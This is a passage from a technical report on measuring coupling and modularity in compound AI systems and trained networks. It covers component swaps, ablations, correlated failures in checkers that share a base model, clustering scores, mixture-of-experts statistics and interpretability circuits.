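A matrix shows where a change might spread, but only through links the analyst knows about. Compilers can trace calls between pieces of code, but there are few comparable tools for tracing data that one model produces and another uses. An agent may also choose its tools while it runs, creating links that a matrix drawn up in advance would not include. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds and picks a suitable outside service instead of always calling the same one.

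The alternative is to change one component and see what else has to change. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) recommends setting explicit rules for a tool's inputs and outputs, then checking whether replacing the tool requires changes outside the agent responsible for it. The number of files or instructions an engineer had to edit outside that agent is a simple measure of coupling.

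Replacing one part can change how another behaves, even if nobody has to edit the other part. To measure this, a tester can run the same tasks twice with the original part, to learn how much results vary by chance, and then once with the replacement. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of drafts in the first run and 11% in the second, but 25% after the team installs a new search engine. The new search engine has clearly affected the checker's output, but the checker may be rejecting more drafts only because more of them are bad. If it has also become less accurate at telling good drafts from bad, its performance depended on the old search engine.

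*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) gave the classic reasons to expect such effects, under the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model makes predictions from several inputs and the typical values of one input change, retraining may alter the weight it gives all the others. When an input has been slightly wrong for a long time, the model has learned to allow for the error, so correcting the input can make its predictions worse.

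Similar problems can arise between models. Engineers may train a second model to correct the first model's output for a slightly different problem, and then a third to correct the second. Improving any one of them can make the whole system worse, which leaves the engineers stuck. Other teams may also read a model's output from a log without telling its owners, who can then break systems they don't know about when they change the model.

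A recent account from Salesforce, a business software company, is much more optimistic. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes a platform that handles about 722,000 calls to language models a day. Each call passes through a common gateway, and a configuration file specifies which model to use. A team can therefore send some requests to a new retrieval model, which finds relevant documents, without changing the main language model. According to Prasad, testing and swapping components separately cut the average time to improve a model from two or three weeks to two or three days.

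The company is reporting on its own system, and another part of the paper describes the drop in experiment time as "from weeks to hours". More importantly, the paper gives no figures for how swapping one component changed the behaviour of the others. It is good evidence that engineers can replace parts easily, but only weak evidence that the remaining parts are unaffected.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because much of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described arises when one model trains on another's output. If a team swaps one part and keeps the other models' weights fixed, those models cannot adapt to the new part. The dependence would return if the team later fine-tuned the language model on documents that the new retrieval model had found.

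Prasad also found that the models' timing was interdependent. After 15 minutes without use, a model that prepares text for searching took about 30 seconds to start, the main language model 150 seconds and a classifier 20 seconds. The total delay was about 180 seconds, because the language model had to wait for a result from the search model. The engineers had expected 150 seconds, since the models could start at the same time. The agent could also miss its time limit even when individual models met theirs.

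Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) point out in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* that changing one model or setting can shift a system's accuracy, speed and cost together. Such a shift is not enough to prove coupling, because a better part should improve the whole system even if every other part works exactly as before.

The result of a swap also depends on the substitute. *Agents that Matter* (2026) tested this on a system of several agents that all used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. It ranked the agents by how much each mattered and replaced them with five smaller open models in turn. Among the substitutes that worked at all, replacing one agent changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. As more agents were replaced, the success rate stayed near its original level through three replacements with Llama-3.1-8B,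 but fell five or six points below it with the Qwen3 models. Agents that ran on the smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, did almost nothing useful, so that test amounted to removing them. Testers should therefore try several substitutes and name them.

Stored memory also complicates tests that replace one model with another. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that when a model took over another's session history, its performance tended to shift towards that of the old model. For example, when Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it checked its work less and came close to the smaller model's level. The shift was smaller but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for whether the earlier answers were correct. They do not claim to have proved that copied habits caused the changes in performance. Still, a tester who replaces a model and keeps its memory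 has replaced only part of what shapes the system's behaviour, so it is worth repeating the test with an empty memory.

### Removing parts

Removing a component avoids having to choose a substitute for it. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) switched five components of an agent on and off in all 32 combinations. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to answer questions from the HotpotQA test. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. Tools were by far the most important component, as combinations with them averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043.

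The other components made the agent worse. In the first set of runs, tools alone scored 0.284, and every larger combination that included tools scored lower. The researchers then repeated 16 of the combinations with ten different random seeds. Tools alone averaged 0.233, so its first score had been unusually high. All five components together averaged 0.177 and scored lower than tools alone on eight of the ten seeds. These figures come from one small model on one test, and a stronger model might handle the extra components better.

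The experiment shows why testers should remove parts in combination. If an agent has two search tools that can do the same job, removing either one has no effect, and a tester who removes one at a time may conclude that the agent needs neither. Removing both reveals the mistake. For parts A and B, the interaction is

S(A and B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(neither),

where S is the score with only those parts of the pair switched on. It is zero if each part adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The difficulty is the number of tests. The 26 separable parts counted in Claude Code would give about 67 million combinations. Testing only pairs is more practical, since there are 325 of them, but it misses effects that need three or more parts.

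Component failures in normal use can serve as removal tests, without a separate experiment. On the Salesforce platform, when the component that runs database queries fails, the agent receives an error message and can try to answer by reasoning from text. Prasad reports that agents stayed available more than 95% of the time during partial outages. Availability only means that the agents still responded, and their answers may have been worse.

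### Limiting an interface

A third kind of test leaves every part in place but restricts what one can pass to another. Drexler proposed withholding information at the boundaries between services as a safety measure, but doing so can also measure coupling. Suppose one agent searches the web and sends notes to a second agent, which writes a report. The tester limits the notes to 500 words, then 50, then a few fixed fields, and scores the report each time. If the reports are as good with 50 words as with 500, the second agent needs little of the information in the longer notes.

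A drop in quality is harder to interpret, because the writer may have lost information it needed or may handle the new format badly. The tester can tell these apart by putting the full notes into the new format and checking whether quality still falls.

Components can be strongly coupled even when a message between them is limited to one word. For example, a safety checker's "approve" or "refuse" can decide whether an action goes ahead. Limiting one interface also doesn't restrict other routes, such as a file that both agents can open or an unintended channel.

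### Parts that share a base model

All of these tests look for influence that passes from one part to another. Two parts can also fail together because they have something in common, such as the same base model or the same training data. Imagine a writer and a checker that are one language model with different instructions. The writer makes a serious mistake on 10% of tasks, and the checker would miss such a mistake on 10% of tasks. If these failures are independent, a mistake gets through on 1% of tasks. In general, if each fails at rate p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail at a rate of

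p² + ρp(1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.5, mistakes get through on 5.5% of tasks, and with a correlation of 1, the checker catches no mistakes. The interface between the two parts is the same in every case.

Sculley and colleagues noticed a version of this in ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Ensembles often work well because their models make different errors, so improving one model can make the ensemble less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others. This matters for current products because many of them use one model in several roles. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) analyses when a designer can achieve more by instructing many copies of the same model and combining their outputs than by making a single query. That question is separate from how often the copies fail on the same inputs.

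An analyst can add the base model to the design structure matrix as a separate part, but the propagation cost may hardly change. If the planner and three of the five tools in the earlier example use one base model, adding it as a seventh part raises the propagation cost only from 31% to 33% (16 of 49 cells filled). Yet a fault in the base model could affect five of the seven parts, including itself. Baldwin and colleagues call this count of affected parts the visibility fan-in, and it is worth publishing for each part alongside the propagation cost.

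Fan-in shows which parts are exposed to a common fault, but not how often they fail together. To measure that, a tester can give the writer and the checker the same 1,000 questions with known answers. If each gets 100 wrong, independent errors would coincide on about ten questions. If the errors coincide on 55, the two parts share a weakness. Some of the excess will come from questions that are hard for any model, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a checker from another developer. If the overlap shrinks, the shared base model probably caused part of it. If it does not, the questions may be hard, or both developers may have trained their models on the same mistaken sources.

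## Testing a trained network for modules

Engineers can replace a search tool because they know where it begins and ends. Nobody has drawn such boundaries inside a trained network, so a tester has to divide its parts into proposed groups and then check whether those groups are modules. A structural test uses only the connections, and a group passes if its members connect mostly to each other. A functional test disables or alters a group and records which abilities get worse. A network can do well on one test and badly on the other, because tightly connected parts may have no distinct job, and the parts that do a particular job may be scattered throughout the network.

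### Scoring the connections

A network consists of units, also called neurons, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. To turn the network into a graph, the analyst makes each unit a node and each weight an edge between two nodes. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of its weight, so the graph shows how strongly two units are connected but not whether one excites or suppresses the other.

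Suppose the analyst divides the graph into k groups. For group i, let W_i be the total strength of the edges that lead out of it. Let vol_i be the total strength of the edges at all its units, so that an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end. The normalised cut, or n-cut, is

n-cut = W_1/vol_1 + W_2/vol_2 + … + W_k/vol_k.

A lower n-cut means a more modular network. If someone picks a group at random and follows one of its edges, with stronger edges more likely to be chosen, n-cut/k is the chance that they end up outside the group.

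The other common score is Q, from the physicist Mark Newman's work on networks. Let m be the total strength of all edges in the graph and e_i the strength of those inside group i. Then

Q = the sum over all groups of [e_i/m − (vol_i/2m)²].

The first term is the share of edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if each unit kept its total amount of connection but its connections were placed at random. Q is near zero when groups are no more internally connected than they would be by chance, and higher when the network is more modular.

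Suppose a network has two groups of three units. Every pair inside a group is connected, one link joins the groups, and all links have strength 1. The network has seven links, and each group has a volume of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29, and Q is 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) ≈ 0.36. With five links between the groups, each group's volume is 11, so the n-cut rises to 5/11 + 5/11 ≈ 0.91 and Q falls to 2 × (3/11 − (11/22)²) ≈ 0.05.

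| Links between the groups | Q | n-cut | Chance of leaving a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 45% |

The analyst has counted two groups in both cases, but in the second they are hardly separate.

### Comparing the score with shuffled networks

Neither score means much alone, because an algorithm that searches for the best division will find one that scores better than a random split, even in a random network. Splitting a large, evenly connected network at random into four equal groups should leave three quarters of each group's connections leading out of it, which gives an n-cut of 3. The clustering algorithm in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) got lower n-cuts, between 2.3 and 2.45, on untrained networks with random weights. A network in which most weights are zero is even easier to divide, wherever the remaining weights are.

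The remedy is to shuffle the weights within each layer, which moves the numbers without changing them, and to score the shuffled copies too. In the 2020 experiments, researchers trained small networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify images. They trained half of the networks with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. They then pruned each network, removing weak connections until 90% were gone, because pressure to save connections may make biological networks modular. They divided every network into four groups of units and compared each trained network with 320 shuffled copies.

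| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 copies | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
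| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

A network that is more modular than all 320 of its shuffled copies ranks above about 99.7% of random networks with the same weights. Pruned networks often, but not always, reached this level. Without dropout, only one of the ten networks trained on photographs did, and five were less modular than all of their copies. The differences are also small. In the most modular set of networks, about 43% of a group's connection strength leads out of the group, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. The paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

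Dropout increased modularity on all three sets of images, even though it encourages each unit to draw on many others, which might be expected to reduce modularity. The researchers left the reason for the increase as an open question.

They also trained networks on random noise with random labels, to see whether training creates clusters when there is no pattern to learn. With 60,000 images, the networks could not memorise the labels. Their n-cuts stayed at the starting level until pruning, and after pruning no network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images and no dropout, the networks did memorise the labels, and all ten had lower n-cuts than every one of their shuffled copies. Modularity therefore seems to come with learning. But memorising random labels involves no subtasks that a person could name, so a low n-cut is poor evidence that a network contains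 parts anyone could understand.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues extended the tests to larger image classifiers. Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were each more modular than about 99% of their shuffled copies. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually did not reach that level unless they were trained with both dropout and pruning.

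The results also depended on the analyst's choices. Small networks were significantly modular when divided into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none was when divided into two. Some networks trained with a standard penalty on large weights scored almost zero because a few units were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the score was clearly above zero. This was sensible because the low score did not describe most of the network, but anyone comparing networks from different years would need a fixed rule for such cases.

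Another experiment tested whether a task's structure affects the network's structure. The researchers placed two narrow images of digits side by side. In one version, both images showed the same digit, and the network had to name it. In the other, the digits were independent, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully read each half separately before combining them. Networks trained on the sums were more modular relative to their shuffled copies, but their raw n-cuts were no lower, so comparing raw scores alone would have missed the effect.

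### Whether a group has a job

The 2020 experiments tested whether clusters matter by disabling them one layer at a time and measuring the loss of accuracy. The part of a cluster within a layer counted as important if it held at least 5% of the layer's units, disabling it reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point, and that reduction was greater than for any of 100 random sets of units of the same size. In a network trained on images of clothing, some parts met all three conditions, but many were too small or made too little difference to accuracy.

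The researchers also disabled pieces in pairs. If disabling piece X does damage by itself but does no further damage once a later piece, Y, is already disabled, X probably sends all its useful information to Y. They used these results to map which pieces feed which, much like the design structure matrix for software. However, they could not tell what any piece did, so none would qualify as a legible component.

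Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) added a second measurement in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. In an ideal modular network, every subtask is necessary, and only one group of units performs it and does nothing else. Disabling a group should then hurt performance (importance), and its units should respond to the same features of the input (coherence). The researchers compared each cluster with 19 random groups from the same layer.

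The clusters were more likely than random groups to be unusually important, but they were not always more important on average, which can happen if a few clusters matter a lot and many matter little. The clusters were also reliably more coherent than random groups, except when the feature was the class of object in the image. So a cluster's units might respond to similar visual patterns without specialising in, say, cats. The connections give a useful shortlist of places to look, but a count of clusters would include many with no special role.

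Another approach is to pick a subtask and look for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and attach an on-off switch to every weight. They then train only the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights still on at the end form the module for that subtask. Reversing all the switches removes the module and shows what the network can do without it.

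They work with weights because two jobs can use the same unit but different weights, so a shared unit may only carry signals for both. In a network that had learned to add and multiply, the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the middle layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

A second experiment tested whether networks reuse a routine. Each network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. The networks learned a separate adding routine for each sum, where an engineer would write one and call it twice. When the researchers removed the weights for the first sum from a recurrent network, which works through its input in steps, accuracy on that sum fell to 2% while accuracy on the other stayed at 100%. In a simple layered network, the figures were 20% and 94%.

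This complicates counting. Any removal test would show that the two adders are separate parts, but the network has two only because it didn't learn to use one twice. A network that did would be better designed and have a lower count.

### Training networks to be modular

Developers can also reward modularity during training. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that is low when the graph is easy to divide, and tried it on very small networks that read digits. In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the mean n-cut (with 12 groups) from 7.11 to 5.51. Seven of ten networks trained with it were more modular than all their shuffled copies, compared with four of ten trained without it. Accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The paper describes this loss as small, but the error rate rose by more than half.

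Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, and the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93. That drop overstates the penalty's effect, because shuffled copies of the new networks averaged 8.14. The penalty had changed the mix of large and small weights, which made any arrangement of them easier to divide, and the trained arrangement was harder to divide than most.

Setting up the groups before training takes less computation. The researchers gave each unit one of ten tags at random, strengthened connections between units with the same tag, weakened the others, and then trained the network as usual. Simple layered networks became more modular with no loss of accuracy, but the method worked much less well on convolutional networks, which are designed for images.

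Later work on language models has made stronger claims. *EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. During training, the router must choose the experts for all the text in a document from one shared pool. *EMO* reports that the model matches standard designs in general performance.

### Modules in large language models

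The clustering results come from image classifiers, while the recent evidence for language models comes mostly from functional tests. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with between 24 billion and 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain.

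Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". For every neuron, the researchers multiplied the difference in its activity between the two prompts by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the prompts and affects the answer. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model.

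Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then interfered with one task's neurons while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. Language was the most separate domain. Interfering with its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on non-language tasks. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, and it was not statistically significant.

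These losses are larger than they would be if the neurons simply stopped working, because the researchers gave each neuron the value it would have had for the opposite answer, which pushes the model towards a mistake. When they used the neuron's average value instead, in one of the six models, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses across domains were still smaller, at 0.6 points in both cases, so the separation is real, but the modules are less essential than the larger losses suggest.

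Tasks in one domain also use similar words, which could make them look alike inside any model. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. The best such grouping matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, got a more mixed result with three smaller models. They measured each neuron's activity on four kinds of text and called the neuron selective if more than 60% of its total activity came from one kind. When the kinds were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1% of neurons were selective. When they were academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, none of the 939,008 neurons were selective.

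Switching off the 2% of neurons most associated with one language badly damaged the network's ability in that language and hardly affected the others. But switching off the "code" neurons cut accuracy on school mathematics problems, written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off the same number of random neurons. The researchers had named the "code" neurons after the text they used to find them, and that name left out much of what the neurons did.

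Armstrong and colleagues conclude that such groups form only where the training text falls into distinct vocabularies, as different languages do. The results of Han and colleagues count against this, since their physical and social tasks were all in English. However, the two teams selected neurons differently. Armstrong and colleagues selected them by average activity, which would miss a neuron that is equally active on biology and history questions but affects the answer to only one of them. The models also differed in size, and Armstrong and colleagues compared school subjects, while Han and colleagues compared kinds of reasoning. Until someone applies both methods to the same models and tasks, the disagreement is as likely to be about measurement as about how modules form.

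### How the choice of basis affects the answer

All these tests also assume that the neuron, or the single weight, is the right unit. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activities h₁ and h₂, and one ability depends on their sum, s = h₁ + h₂, while another depends on their difference, d = h₁ − h₂. Switching off either neuron damages both abilities, so a tester who switches off neurons finds no modules. A tester who describes the same layer by s and d can set s to zero without changing d, and finds two completely separate modules. The results differ only because the testers chose different bases, or sets of directions used to describe the layer's activity.

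There is some reason to prefer neurons, because each applies a nonlinear function to its own input and so does part of the computation. The lists of numbers a language model passes from layer to layer have no such natural directions.

Academic subjects show how much the count can depend on this choice. Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons devoted to a subject, yet a simple classifier that took weighted sums of neuron activity could identify the subject of a question more than 85% of the time. We would therefore count no subject modules if we looked for selective neurons, but four if we counted every subject that can be read from the activity. The second count is too high, because the classifier shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, or that one subject could be removed without affecting the others.

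Even when neurons are the unit, the result depends on the cut-off. Han and colleagues found that tasks in the same domain shared 5.4 times as many neurons as tasks in different domains when they took the top 0.05% of neurons for each task, but only 1.4 times as many when they took the top 5%. Some of this decline is a mathematical effect of comparing larger sets. The decline also suggests that small specialised cores exist within a larger group of neurons that many tasks share, a structure that is hard to express as a number of modules.

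### Model size, training stage and time

Useful evidence for a trend comes from comparing the same measurement across models. Han and colleagues report results for each of their six models. In the table, the overlap ratio is the share of neurons in common within domains divided by the share in common across domains. The damage ratio is the accuracy lost within domains divided by the accuracy lost across domains.

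| Model | Weights (billions) | Overlap ratio | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 24 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large | 123 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

Neither ratio rises clearly with size. The two Qwen2.5 models are the best comparison because they belong to one family, and the larger is slightly less modular on both measures. All six models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the table covers too short a period to show change over time.

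Han and colleagues also tested the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, which has 124 million weights. It could do the language tasks but failed at the three kinds of reasoning, and the only clear module they found in it was for language. Modules for reasoning seem to appear once a model can reason, so part of any rise in the number of modules would only reflect a rise in the number of abilities. This test is the closest thing to a comparison between generations, but GPT-2 differs from the newer models in size, data and training all at once.

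Armstrong and colleagues did find that switching off a language's neurons had a larger effect in larger models. It reduced the average probability that the model gave to the correct next piece of text in that language by a factor of about 6 in a model with 1.5 billion weights, 9 in one with 3 billion and 29 in one with 7 billion. But three different developers trained the models on different data, so size may not be the cause. The proportion of selective neurons also did not rise steadily with size.

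Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, looked at stages of training instead. They trained a model with 410 million weights from scratch and measured it after every step. They used the same kind of neuron scores as Han and colleagues but took the top 1%. Before any training, two closely related grammar tasks shared 15% of their top neurons, compared with the 1% expected by chance. By step 85 they shared 54%, and most of the rise came in two sudden jumps.

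The starting figure shows that similar prompts can produce overlap even in a network that has learned nothing. Every study of this type therefore needs an untrained copy of the model as a baseline, just as n-cut needs shuffled copies. The other results are weak evidence about how modules form, because they come from two runs of one small model, and 85 steps cover only about 180 million pieces of text. Li and Li also predict that modules for physical reasoning will appear at a model size between 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion weights, but they have not yet measured this.

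None of these studies applies the same test to successive generations of models, so they cannot show whether trained networks are becoming more or less modular. Researchers could do this with model families whose weights are public, such as Llama and Qwen. They would run the same tasks on each generation, keep the cut-off and the method of interference fixed, and subtract the result for an untrained copy of each model. The comparison should include only tasks that every generation can do, with new abilities reported separately. Otherwise, the results would mostly reflect changes in ability rather than modularity.

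## Experts, circuits and other parts counted inside large models

Engineers draw some boundaries inside a network before they train it. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers contain many small expert networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Salatiello treats this as explicit modularity, as opposed to structures that emerge during training. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks reach their answers, have built tools that find and list emergent structures. Both approaches produce numbers easily, but a rise or fall in those numbers is harder to interpret.

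### How a router chooses experts

When a token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer, the model represents it as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a table of learned weights, which gives one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and converts them into shares that add up to 1. The chosen experts each process x, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the shares:

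output = α₁m₁(x) + α₂m₂(x) + … + α_k m_k(x),

where each m is a chosen expert and each α is its share. Suppose a router keeps two experts, with scores of 2.1 and 1.1. The usual conversion, called softmax, gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the remaining experts do no work on this token. The next such layer has its own router and its own experts, so expert 17 in one layer has no special connection with expert 17 in the next.

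Salatiello distinguishes hard routing, in which each module is either on or off, from soft routing, in which every module contributes to some degree. Hard routing saves computation, but ordinary training cannot adjust an on-off choice, because a slightly different score usually leaves the choice unchanged. The layer described above makes a hard choice of experts but gives them soft shares, so training can raise or lower the scores of the chosen experts.

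All the experts in a layer normally start with the same layout. Sun and Guyon call such modules homogeneous. The experts come to differ only because the router sends them different tokens, so engineers can't predict what any of them will do.

### Expert counts and active shares

Because most experts are idle at any moment, developers report two sizes, the total number of weights (also called parameters) and the number active for each token. The French company Mistral AI publishes both numbers for its open models, whose weights anyone can download.

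| Model | Date | Total weights (billions) | Active weights (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | December 2025 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 | 41 | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | 119 | 6 | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1,050 | 52 | 5.0% |

Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) presented both of the 2025 models. Ministral 14B is dense, which means that it uses all its weights for every token. Mistral was therefore using both designs at once, and a data series that switched from one product line to the other would show a large change that never happened.

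Sources differ even on the number of active weights in Large 4. When Mistral AI previewed the model in early October 2026, Gerke's *Large 4* reported about 49 billion. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) later gave 52 billion, along with a separate part of 1.6 billion weights that processes images. Leaving out the image part would not fully explain the difference. Both figures round to an active share of about 5%, but the gap of about 3 billion weights is almost half the active part of Small 4.

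Small 4 has 128 experts, four of which are active for each token, according to Mistral AI. Large 4 also has 128 and uses four, plus one shared expert that processes every token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which cites the developer's description. Counting experts would therefore give the two models the same number of parts, although Large 4 has almost nine times as many weights. Counting the experts in each layer separately would give a different total. For example, a model with 60 such layers would have 60 × 128 = 7,680 expert networks.

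The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the experts have in common. Let A be the weights in Large 4 that always run, including the shared expert, and let E be the weights in the 128 experts that the router chooses from. Since 4 of 128 is one in 32,

A + E = 1,050 billion and A + E/32 = 52 billion.

This gives about 1,030 billion for E and 20 billion for A, if all 128 experts are the same size and both totals cover the same parts of the model. Nearly 40% of the weights used for any one token would then be used for every token. The experts take up almost all the storage, but a fault in the shared weights could affect everything the model does.

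Between Large 3 and Large 4, total weights grew by 56% and active weights by 27%, so the active share fell. A developer can lower that share by adding experts or by choosing fewer of them for each token. Only adding experts changes the number of parts, so the share does not show how many parts a model has. The figures also cover only one developer over less than a year. Chinese open models score higher than Large 4 on the general index that Mistral AI cites, so even a clear trend in these figures would not describe the strongest open models.

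### Whether an expert has a job that people can name

Mistral AI says that its 128 experts enable "efficient scaling and specialization". The efficiency follows from the arithmetic. There must also be some specialisation, since the router sends different tokens to different experts, but an expert can specialise in something that has no name, such as tokens that share an obscure statistical pattern.

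One reason to expect this is that developers usually train routers to spread tokens evenly, so that no expert goes unused. With perfectly even traffic and four of 128 experts active, each expert would process about 3% of tokens. If 30% of the training text were computer code, and some experts processed only code, it would take about 38 of them to handle it all, rather than a single "code expert". The router can also choose any of about 10.7 million sets of four experts in each layer, so a function could belong to a combination of experts rather than to any one of them.

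To find out what an expert does, a tester could run text of known kinds through the model and record which experts receive each token. An expert that receives 3% of all tokens but 12% of the tokens in code looks like a code expert. But it might process brackets, which are also common in mathematics. The "code" neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found had the same problem. Experts might also divide text by language but not by academic subject, as the neurons in those models did.

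Switching an expert off is a better test, but the tester has to decide whether another expert can replace it. If the tester sets the expert's output to zero, the loss of accuracy measures what the expert was contributing. If the router can pick the next-ranked expert instead, the loss shows whether the model needs that particular expert. An expert with a near-duplicate would seem important in the first version and unnecessary in the second.

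Developers can also train the router to group experts more usefully, as *EMO* does with its shared pool for each document. Nearly every document contains commas, so a pool that specialised in commas would not help tell documents apart, but a pool for medicine might. Training therefore favours organising experts by subject, and a developer who needed only some subjects could try removing the other pools. The design makes nameable experts more likely, but each pool would still have to pass the legibility test.

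Until someone runs such tests, experts have clear boundaries but unknown functions, so a model with 128 experts may have no components that people can interpret.

### Features and the size of the dictionary

Most interpretability research instead starts with functions whose boundaries nobody knows. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activity. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart and the concepts rarely occur together. The number of parts therefore depends on whether you count neurons or concepts.

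A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover such directions, called features. It takes a list of activities x from the model and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df,

where E, b and D are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry in f says how strongly one feature is present, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those features. Training minimises

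‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises activating many features at once, so that each feature might represent something simple.

The researcher chooses both n, the number of entries in f, and λ, the strength of the penalty, before training begins. With a small n, one feature may have to cover all punctuation. With a larger n, the autoencoder can have separate features for commas, full stops and brackets, even though the language model is the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports that typical autoencoders have millions of entries. If a report says that a model has a million features, that number therefore mostly reflects the researcher's choice of n.

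Features also show what information is present without showing how the model computes or uses it. To find out how, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of nodes and connections that together perform a task. Gao and colleagues cite earlier circuits, built from autoencoder features, that have thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. They warn that circuits found this way may partly reflect the abstractions that researchers chose.

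### Circuits in networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues avoided the dictionary by training language models that are easier to interpret. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in the model to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot easily contribute to many tasks at once. Mixture-of-experts models, though also called sparse, are dense by this standard because nearly all the weights inside each expert are nonzero.

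The researchers trained the models on Python code and then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. They trained on-off switches for the nodes to keep both the error and the number of remaining nodes low. Switching a node off froze it at its average activity, so that it carried no information about the particular input.

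The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Disabling only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron signals that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark. We could describe the same information with one feature for single marks and another for double marks, so even in a circuit this small, the parts we name depend on the basis we choose.

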